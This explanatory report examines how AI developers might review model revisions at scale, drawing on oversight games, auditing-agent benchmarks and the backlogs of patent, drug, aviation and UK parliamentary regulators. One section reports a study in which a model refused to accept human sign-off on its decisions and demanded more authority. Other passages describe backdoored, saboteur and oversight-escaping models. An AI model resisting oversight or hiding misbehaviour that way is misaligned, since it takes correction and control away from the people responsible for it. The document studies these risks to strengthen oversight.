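Each model got separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model 400 points ahead there would win about 91% of the votes. The researchers then fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game, and used them to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a model 400 points stronger:

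| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two stronger models argue over three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Play five villagers who must identify one secret enemy through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Larger gaps lower the estimates further.

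Besides these percentages, it matters how each side's performance changes with general ability. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not get better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but no better at hiding them. A developer choosing a review procedure would want one like the debate, where extra ability helps the reviewer more than its opponent.

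The estimates come from simplified games in which researchers instructed now well-outdated models to misbehave, so they shouldn't be used as failure rates for reviewing training data. They are better evidence that an AI reviewer's performance depends heavily on the task, and that one that does well on code may do badly on a revision to a model's values.

### A chain of ten overseers

A developer could narrow the gap by adding intermediate steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next model once it has passed. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table already assume the developer uses the best number of steps. Extra steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95% in some hypothetical games that favour the Guard, but a single step seemed best in games that favour the Houdini.

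Every overseer in a chain has to succeed, so their chances multiply. A chain of ten overseers, each 90% reliable, succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each overseer would have to be about 99% reliable.

This calculation assumes that the overseers fail independently. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the chain would hold 90% of the time, as often as a single overseer. Correlated errors therefore weaken a panel, where any one reviewer can catch the fault, but they can make a chain safer, because a chain breaks if any one overseer fails. This helps little if the overseers share a fault that none of them can see.

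Engels and colleagues also express repeated risk as a half-life, the point at which the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If every round carries a 10% chance of permanent failure, the half-life is 6.6 rounds, and at 1% it is 69 rounds. A developer completing one round a month would reach the half-life in less than seven months at 10% risk and in nearly six years at 1%.

Progress on the technique may be quick. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. But Anthropic could measure the result against known right answers, which an overseer in a real chain does not have.

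### Agents that audit finished models

AI reviewers have advanced furthest in testing finished models, and developers already use them for this before release. An *auditing agent* is an AI system that questions another model, often in hundreds of conversations, and looks for bad behaviour that nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three. One, which Anthropic developed for its assessment of Claude 4, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Another writes new tests, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to.

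The company's current audit is much larger. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, an investigator model conducts 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 human-written scenarios, and a separate model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri*, a similar public tool, drew out deception and attempts to undermine oversight when the company ran it on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions.

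These audits are more than a formality, because they can show that a newer model is worse than an older one. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on the automated audit. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, although Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1.

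The same card includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", as did a card that Anthropic published in June. A Claude model therefore comments on people's judgment of a Claude model, as well as helping to produce the evidence for that judgment. Publishing the review is useful because readers can see any objections it raises, but the review isn't an independent opinion.

The best test of auditing agents so far gives mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, a secret political loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each one and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The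 best additional tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the test model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator found the behaviour more than 80% of the time when the model had learned from documents describing it. The tools helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after stronger training against confessing. Developers shape values partly through example conversations, so the harder case is more relevant here. A larger investigator would probably do better. But every model in the benchmark had something to find, so these figures don't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model.

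In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and wrongly flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging for arrangements in which an AI investigates and a person decides, but the test included only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

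### Who reviews the reviewer?

If people can't check an AI's revisions, they may be equally unable to check the AI that reviews them. Adding another AI to check the reviewer raises the same question. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission discussion site, adds that the systems at each level are often the same model with different instructions. They can then all approve a claim that none of them has verified. The piece compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid for their ratings. It overstates its case by treating human review as impossible and automated review as worthless, but the experiments on correlated errors support its main concern.

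Checking a sample of the AI's decisions and correcting for its mistakes works for common faults but mostly fails for rare ones. People can also plant faults to test whether a reviewer shares the blind spots of the author or of another reviewer. Suppose a developer gives two reviewers the same 200 planted faults and each misses 20. If their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the same faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both should miss about 12 of the same faults. That difference would be hard to mistake for chance, and a developer could run the test in an afternoon.

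People can avoid needing an endless series of reviewers, each checking the last, if they can compare some reviewer's verdicts with answers they already know. AuditBench does this for auditing agents. As with human reviewers, the test covers only the kinds of fault that people have thought to plant, and it leaves out more when the AI understands the subject better than they do.

The evidence suggests that using AI reviewers from different developers does little to make their errors more independent. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim added three Gemini models to their comparison, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found that, when estimating quantities, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than other models.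 Thirty different models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty answers from the same model would be worth about 1.1.

Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. The error correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07. However, the small models chose the better answer only about two-thirds of the time. On the general test, a majority vote of a mixed panel was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok, at 91.5% against 93.3%. On a safety test, where the frontier models were much less reliable, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A weak reviewer might therefore be most useful for raising objections for a person to read, without having an equal vote.

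A rival company's model may still be worth using as a reviewer because it addresses conflicts of interest, even if it does little about shared mistakes. The model has no part in writing the revisions, and its developer has less reason to want them approved.

In debate, one model looks for flaws in another's argument, which allows a judge to rule on a question she couldn't have investigated alone. Engels and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since stronger debaters did not fool the judge more often in their main test. But they estimated that debate would do barely better than a coin toss at a gap of 400 points, and on another set of questions, more capable judges did little better. They also warn that advanced debaters might collude and that some false positions may be easier to argue for.

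None of these replies makes it safe for an AI to approve every revision alone, because a single mistake can be very expensive. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two examples from ordinary software. In 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers also describe how a company that relies too heavily on AI could gradually let its safeguards weaken, which a later model could exploit. An AI reviewer that people have stopped checking would be one such safeguard.

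The evidence is strongest for an AI reviewer that adds objections to a human review, since people can investigate the objections it raises and are no worse off if it raises none. An AI filter could suit low-stakes revisions if people keep checking a sample of the revisions it lets through. No experiment here comes close to showing that an AI's approval could replace a person's for revisions that affect honesty or human oversight.

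### A model that argued against human sign-off

An AI system with authority to act may also resist human checks. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on contrasting constitutions and measured how hard they resisted giving up power. One constitution, based on Aristotle's ethics, encouraged self-respect and deliberate choice over obedience. In a simulated law firm, a Qwen model trained on it decided which documents were confidential and had to be withheld from the other side in a lawsuit.

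According to the model's instructions, it worked without sign-off because human review of every document "does not scale". One case had involved 412,000 documents. Associates checked about 2% of the model's decisions each week and agreed with 99.1% of those they checked. Another AI, playing a junior partner, then suggested that a person check every confidentiality decision before documents left the firm.

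The model replied that full review would add weeks or months to each case and change very little, and that human reviewers disagree anyway. It offered a trial in which an associate would recheck 500 documents. When the partner said sign-off might become firm policy and asked whether the model would comply, it answered "No" and demanded a written extension of its authority. An AI judge scored its resistance 9 out of 10.

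This is one conversation, and the researchers set it up in ways that favoured resistance. The model's training favoured independence, its instructions supplied the argument about scale, and its partner had only a weak reason for the change. Models trained on a constitution that emphasised obedience resisted less but were more willing to help with harmful requests. The score measures how hard the model resisted, regardless of whether it had a good case.

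The model was right that reading 412,000 documents would take a great deal of time and that its own record was excellent. But if associates would disagree with 0.9% of its decisions, that amounts to about 3,700 documents in this lawsuit alone, and wrongly releasing a single confidential document can damage a client. The proposed trial would probably turn up only four or five disagreements, too few to show how often serious mistakes occur. The partners could accept every fact the model cited and still require a person's signature on the documents where a mistake would do the most harm.

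## Regulators with backlogs: patents, drugs and aircraft

For decades, government agencies have had more to approve than they can comfortably read, and three American agencies have coped in different ways. The Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners little time for each application. The FDA accepted deadlines for reviewing new drugs in return for money to hire more reviewers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking. Records from all three show what happened to the quality of their decisions.

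### Patent examiners with half the time

A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. US examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, which covers reading it, searching, writing a decision and answering the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that the applicant deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse in that time is supposed to grant one. Too little time therefore leads mostly to wrong approvals. Granting a patent also takes almost no written justification, while an applicant who is refused can argue, amend the application or file again.

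Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, measured how much the hours matter by following about 9,000 examiners through promotions. With each promotion, the office cuts an examiner's allotted hours for the same kind of application by 10 to 15%. The study used more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

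Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself before and after promotion, rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, because people who stay for ten years may differ from those who leave. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so a promoted examiner doesn't start receiving better ones. Examiners are also promoted at different points in their careers, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

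| Pay grade | Hours for a compound-tool application | Hours for an AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

The average grant rate was 68%, so a rise of 18.6 points is large. It shrinks to 10.3 points when the researchers estimate the effect of experience separately. The most persuasive evidence is how grant rates change between promotions. An examiner's grant rate jumps when a promotion cuts her hours, then tends to fall if she stays at the same grade for several years, apparently because she gets better at building a case for refusal. It rises again at the next promotion. Grant rates don't climb when examiners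 get pay rises within a grade, which involve no cut in hours.

Refusals for obviousness fell the most. They usually take the longest, because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents, none of which describes the whole invention. A hurried reviewer of AI revisions might likewise skip the slow checks first, such as comparing a revision with others in the batch.

Nobody could re-examine all these patents for validity, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at US-patented inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. Both foreign offices granted patents on about 44% of these inventions. The rate was seven percentage points lower for US patents granted by examiners at the highest grade than for those granted at the lowest. The extra patents granted at higher grades must therefore have been weaker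 than average, though this doesn't prove that any particular one was invalid. If every examiner had as many hours per application as those at GS-7, the US office would issue an estimated 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

Promotion could also loosen supervision, which would produce some of the same results, but a later study of drug patents helps to rule this out. In 2010, the office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) reports that signs of validity then improved for "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as the dose or how a patient takes the drug. Promotion had the opposite effect, lowering by about ten percentage points the share of these patents that the European office also allowed.

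Promotion had no such effect on patents for active ingredients. A chemical structure is clearly defined and fairly easy to search for, so examiners may already have had enough time for those patents. A change to a model's honesty is more like a secondary drug patent, because much of the work is deciding what it covers.

Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that giving examiners 50% more time for a single year's secondary drug patents would bring cheaper generic versions to market sooner, by a total of 16.9 years across all the affected drugs. By their estimate, the savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the extra staff costs. They leave open whether lower profits would discourage enough new research to cancel out the gain.

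### A long queue in America and a surge in Japan

The US patent office has a backlog even though its reviews are short. Applications waiting for a first examination reached a record of about 838,000 in January 2025 and fell below 800,000 later that year. *特許庁の最近の取組について* (安田, 2025), a presentation by a Japan Patent Office official, compares waiting times in 2023. Applicants waited an average of 20.3 months for a first response and 24.8 months for a final decision in the US, compared with 9.5 and 14 months in Japan.

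AI-written applications are unlikely to explain the American queue. US applications fell 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019, while the number of patents granted barely changed, according to IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). A queue of that size can take years to clear even when fewer applications arrive.

Japan had the opposite experience. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) records 30,507 patent applications in November 2025 and 82,188 in December. Applications for the whole year rose by 51,458, or 17%. December's total exceeded November's by 51,681, so December accounts for essentially all of the annual growth.

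Naito notes that the Japanese trade press linked the surge to AI tools that make applications cheaper to draft. But in June 2026, Herrera and Criado wrote in *AI and the patent system* that there was still no convincing official explanation. Such a sudden jump looks more like a few applicants filing in bulk than thousands of inventors adopting the same software in the same month, though AI could have made bulk filing affordable.

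The surge did not immediately slow examination. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) reports no major change in the time to a first response. A slowdown could still come, because Japanese examiners start work only when an applicant requests an examination, which can be up to three years after filing. Some of December's applicants may never request one. If most do, the work could arrive in 2028, and the examiners' managers may not have a larger budget to handle it, despite plenty of warning.

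Patent attorneys in Japan and South Korea have set up their first joint working group in 45 years of exchanges because they fear that AI-made applications without expert checking could delay the examination of inventions that deserve protection, as 서 (2026) reported for the South Korean newspaper Financial News. Well-written AI applications may be the more lasting problem. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* quotes current and former lawyers at Google and Meta who say that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer applications drafted by AI. Examiners who treat sloppy writing as a warning would lose that signal, since a well-written application can still describe something obvious.

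### Drug reviewers with deadlines

Before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it wanted to review a new drug. Patients with fatal diseases and companies losing sales objected to the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 charged companies for reviews and used the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. Its original goal for ordinary drugs was 12 months. It now aims to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or six for drugs that promise a significant improvement.

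KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The average can exceed the deadline because the deadline covers one round of review, and the FDA can ask for more evidence and begin another. The extra staff account for part of the drop. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

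In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds that the maker would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

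The FDA objected the next day. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the figures, and that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times might be unusual, and so a poor comparison group.

Carpenter admitted some of the mistakes the FDA had found but said the agency's records also contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem in his corrected figures. That works out to about 13 drugs, so reclassifying two or three of them could noticeably change the result. He maintained that the conclusion was still right.

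A longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once six-month deadlines applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate dropped almost twelvefold by the eighth. Approvals of ordinary drugs bunched in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it, a shift that is hard to explain without the deadline.

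The link with safety is less certain, but it held up in further checks. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also prompted more safety alerts. This could be because reviewers take longest over the riskiest drugs, which then pile up near the deadline, but Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for a drug's disease, novelty and priority status. They also got similar results when they compared deadline approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. Their data on advisory meetings suggest that deadlines do the most harm to the last steps of review, when the agency settles the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks.

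In an independent study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that about 20% of drug approvals come in a rush before the December holidays, and that adverse effects are more common with those drugs. No law sets this deadline, and Cohen and colleagues describe the habit as worldwide. Their findings strengthen the case and make the dispute over Carpenter's original numbers less important. It is well established that deadlines affect when regulators decide. Rushed decisions are probably worse, but nobody has assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

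Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agency could spread its approvals more evenly over the year. They also suggest putting some of the drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second look before the final go-ahead. An AI developer could easily copy the second remedy by rechecking whatever people approved in the last few days before a training run.

### Aircraft makers who certify their own designs

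The FAA has long let private individuals carry out checks on its behalf. Since 2009, large manufacturers have been able to run departments that do this, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, employees paid by the company judge for the FAA whether a design meets FAA rules. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

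Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had by then crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Governments around the world grounded the aircraft, and several investigations examined how the software had passed certification.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system, but later increased how far it could move the tail's stabiliser at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. FAA engineers did not get a full account of the stronger version. An international panel of aviation regulators likewise concluded in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete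 system, because the information was scattered across documents that different people reviewed.

According to the House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, at least four of Boeing's delegated employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA, knew about a 2012 simulator test and did not tell the agency. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated staff, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

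Such employees have the strongest reasons to stay quiet, and they may also share the designers' assumptions, much as AI reviewers share errors with the models whose work they check. But people who work with a design every day understand it better than a visiting official does. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended the delegation system as effective.

Government staff might not have caught the problem either. FAA officials, not Boeing employees, decided how much training MAX pilots would need, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS. Like the surveillance court's judges, the officials were independent but relied on the applicant for their facts.

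Congress kept delegation but restricted it. A law passed in December 2020 requires FAA approval of the employees whom manufacturers choose for this work, requires companies to disclose safety-critical information, and makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with delegated staff. It also stops the FAA from delegating certain critical design features until its own people have examined the assumptions behind them. That last rule would be useful for AI revisions because delegation would depend on whether anyone has checked the assumptions, not just on how much work there is.

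Boeing changed more slowly than the law did. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against its delegated staff harder but still possible. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault, so the accident is weak evidence about how Boeing certifies designs, but the FAA responded by capping production at 38 MAX aircraft a month and adding inspections.

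The FAA had also taken back a more routine task, issuing the certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped Boeing from doing this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of the job, with FAA inspectors and Boeing employees issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This frees inspectors for other work and lets the agency keep comparing its own weeks with Boeing's. A difference between them would be a reason to look more closely. A month later, the FAA raised the production cap to 42.

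### Regulators that use AI themselves

Since 2025, regulators, like AI developers, have also begun using AI to help with reviews. In June of that year the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language-model assistant, to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help review trial plans. The agency's leaders said some tasks that had taken days now took minutes. In July some employees told CNN that Elsa made up studies, so they had to check its output. In December 2025 the FDA gave staff the option of using AI agents for tasks with several steps, including parts of pre-approval reviews.

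In October 2025 the US patent office began a trial in which an automated search runs before an examiner opens the application. The applicant receives a list of up to ten earlier documents that may count against the application, and can then narrow or withdraw it. This seems a better use of AI than summarizing documents faster, because it adds to the search, which examiners cut when they run out of time. It might also persuade some applicants to drop weak claims before an examiner spends time on them. It would help less with judging obviousness, where the examiner has to see how documents combine.

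Announcements about these tools mostly concern speed. A fair test would be whether reviewers spend the saved hours on more careful decisions, as patent office examiners could with the two extra hours they got in 2010, or whether managers expect more decisions instead.

### What waiting costs and what hurrying costs

Faster drug approval has almost certainly saved lives. In a 2008 cost-benefit study of the user-fee law, the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the law all the damage from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years of life lost. Carpenter and colleagues link the safety problems they studied to tens of thousands of extra hospital admissions, bad reactions and deaths, but they also accept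 that deadlines may do more good than harm overall.

The balance depends on how many faults another month would catch. Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 revisions, 20 of them harmful, and an extra month of review would raise the share of harmful ones that people catch from 70% to 90%. The month would stop four more harmful revisions and delay 980 sound ones. It would be worthwhile if one harmful revision did more damage than delaying 245 sound ones by a month. The developer probably shouldn't wait on revisions that make answers shorter or friendlier, but a month's delay seems well worth it for revisions that could teach a model to deceive the people who check it.

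Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone notices an agency's missed deadline at once, while a poor decision may take years to show and is hard to measure. The FDA's budget depended on meeting deadlines. People who die before a drug is approved are also easy to overlook, which is why patients' groups had to campaign for faster reviews. At an AI company, delay mainly hurts the company itself, so it hardly needs anyone to campaign against backlogs. Mistakes in a model's values hurt users and perhaps everyone else, but few of these people have a say in the company's decisions.

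The comparison with regulators has limits, and most of them make the developer's position look worse. Applicants to an agency are separate from one another, so a wrongly granted patent for a folding chair plays no part in writing later applications. A model with a harmful revision, however, may write its successor's training data. Separate applicants also check on each other, because a rival harmed by a bad patent can pay lawyers to challenge it. Nobody outside an AI company has both the access and the incentive to challenge a particular batch of training conversations.

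Approved products also stay mostly the same. A pill keeps the same ingredients after approval, so doctors can collect years of experience with it, and aircraft designs change slowly. Medical devices approved for their resemblance to earlier ones are a partial exception. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to start collecting that experience again each time. It has one advantage over regulators, since it can switch off a bad model in an afternoon once someone notices the model is bad, whereas a bad patent can block competitors for years.

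Finally, investigators can often trace harm back to the regulated product that caused it. The MAX carried flight recorders, and the second crash resembled the first so closely that regulators soon suspected a common cause. Drug companies and hospitals report side effects by the name of the drug. But an AI developer with a complete record of the revisions it approved may still be unable to tell which one caused a model to hide its mistakes, or whether several did so in combination.

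## Delegated legislation: how legislatures handle more rules than they can read

Drug reviewers and patent examiners look at every application, but most members of a legislature never read the thousands of rules that become law each year under its authority. These rules are *delegated legislation*, law that ministers or agencies make under powers granted by statute. The legislature votes on the main policy, leaves the detail to the minister or agency, and usually keeps some right to reject the resulting rules. An AI developer delegates in a similar way when it approves written principles and lets a model generate training material from them.

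### How British ministers make law

In the United Kingdom, each House of Parliament considers a proposed Act in several stages, including one in which members examine it line by line and suggest amendments. The finished Act may give a minister the power to make further law, usually in a document called a *statutory instrument*. For example, an Act might require drivers to hold a licence and let the minister set the fees and forms. The Act that grants the power is called the *parent Act*, and it normally also sets how much say Parliament has over the instruments.

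The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied* (2021) describes the main procedures. They differ mostly in what happens if Parliament does nothing:

| Procedure | When the instrument becomes law | If Parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Usually before Parliament receives it | It stays law |
| Draft affirmative | After both Houses approve it | It never becomes law |
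| Made affirmative, for urgent cases | Usually before Parliament approves it | It lapses, usually after 28 or 40 days |

About three-quarters of the instruments that Parliament receives follow the negative procedure, according to *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021), written for the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. Under this procedure, Parliament is taken to consent to an instrument unless either House annuls it within 40 days.

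Parliament can almost never amend an instrument, though the few exceptions include instruments made under Acts on the census and on civil emergencies. A member who objects to one clause therefore has to reject the whole instrument. The Study of Parliament Group's *Evidence on delegated legislation* (1996) argued that this discourages close reading, since even the government can't correct a mistake without withdrawing the instrument and starting again. Reviewers who can only accept or reject a whole batch of training data have the same problem, but a developer can easily solve it by letting them reject single items.

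### A veto that Parliament hardly uses

UK ministers and other bodies made about 3,000 to 3,500 instruments a year up to 2015, and Parliament had some power over about 1,200 of them, according to the Lords Constitution Committee's report *The Legislative Process*. The number later fell, but the instruments had been getting longer.

Parliament very rarely rejects an instrument. Mitchell's *The dangers of delegated legislation* cites a 2016 lecture in which Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, counted 17 rejections among the 170,000 instruments made since 1950, or one in 10,000. The House of Commons last rejected one in October 1979, when MPs annulled an order that removed a price cap on paraffin.

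Even these few cases overstate how often MPs have overruled a minister. The government itself proposed six of the Commons rejections on a list it gave to Parliament, recorded in Hansard (2002). Four of those six were rejections of its own draft orders on constituency boundaries in 1969. Counts differ because some lists include documents that aren't strictly statutory instruments, but all the counts are small.

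A low rejection rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, as the surveillance court's record showed, so it helps to know how often anyone discussed the instruments. In the parliamentary session that ended in April 2021, ministers laid more than 800 instruments under the negative procedure, and MPs debated eight, or about 1%. Five of those debates took place after the 40 days had run out, when it was unclear whether a vote against the instrument would have any legal effect. Fox and Fowler blame the government's control of the Commons timetable, which lets ministers decide whether and when MPs debate objections to ministers' own instruments. A developer would make the same mistake by letting the team that wants a revision approved schedule its review.

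However, MPs had asked to debate only 13 of the 800, so most went undebated by choice. In many cases that was probably sensible, because many instruments change a fee or a date. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, looked at the length of debates and found signs that members scrutinise instruments more fully when they have chosen to discuss them than when the rules oblige them to. Requiring a vote on every instrument might therefore not increase scrutiny.

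The House of Lords has been slightly bolder. *Government by Diktat* (2021), a report by its Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, counts six government defeats on five instruments since 1968. In the most recent, in October 2015, the Lords voted to delay cuts to tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families. The government abandoned the cuts a month later. But it had commissioned a review, which recommended letting the Commons override the Lords on instruments. Ministers didn't adopt the proposal and warned that they might act if the Lords did the same again. The unelected Lords therefore have good reason to save their veto for extreme cases.

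### Committees that decide what deserves attention

Parliament as a whole can't read the instruments, so small committees read them and tell the other members which few are worth their time. The committees can't reject an instrument.

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, whose members come from both Houses, checks whether the parent Act gives the minister the power to make each instrument, whether the drafting is sound and whether the meaning is clear. It does not judge the merits of the policy. According to the committee's *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, it examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024 to 2026 session, or roughly 20 at each weekly meeting, and reported 138 of them to Parliament. It doubted that the minister had the legal power in 21 cases, or 1.6% of those examined, and cited defective drafting 49 times.

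All but one of the reported instruments followed the negative procedure or needed no parliamentary procedure. When a draft needs Parliament's approval, departments routinely send it to the committee's lawyers, who can get problems fixed before the formal check. The instruments that Parliament is least likely to debate therefore also tend to miss the early check that seems to work best.

The committee publishes results by department. It reported eight of the Ministry of Defence's 22 instruments and none of the tax authority's 18. These numbers are small, but an AI developer could use such a table as factories use inspection records, and read more of what comes from a source with a poor record.

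The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee in the Lords considers policy. It reads every instrument on which either House could vote, and its *Sixth Report* (2026) divides them into those that need the House's special attention, those that get a paragraph of information, and those that get no comment. One ground for special attention is that an instrument is politically or legally important. In April 2026 the committee applied this ground to the *Taking Control of Goods (Miscellaneous Amendments)* regulations, which other members might easily have skipped because of their title. The regulations concern the seizure of people's belongings to pay debts.

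This is a small operation, with ten members and five staff, three of them advisers, listed in the same report. Departments laid 700 instruments in one recent 12-month period, according to Local Government Lawyer. If the three advisers divided these equally, each would read about one every working day. That is enough time to read most of them properly, and few people who approve AI revisions can expect as much.

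When Britain left the European Union, the government estimated it would need 800 to 1,000 extra instruments. The committee split into two and borrowed 11 members until the surge passed. Adding reviewers is a good way to handle a temporary surge like this one.

### What the committees' attention changes

A report from one of these committees can expose a bad decision without stopping it. In 2021 the government proposed regulations requiring almost everyone working inside a care home to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee objected that the government hadn't analysed the effect on care homes and, unusually, questioned the minister. He acknowledged that this information should have been available with the regulations. The Lords then passed a motion of regret by 221 votes to 211. Such a motion records disapproval but has no legal effect, so the regulations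 went ahead.

The committees have more influence before anyone votes. Under a law passed for Brexit, ministers could choose the procedure for certain instruments, and committees in both Houses could recommend moving one from the negative to the affirmative procedure. The advice wasn't binding, but as of 2021 the government had accepted it every time. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee works even earlier, examining the powers a bill would grant. *The Legislative Process* credits it with persuading governments to amend those powers and making ministers and officials more careful when drafting.

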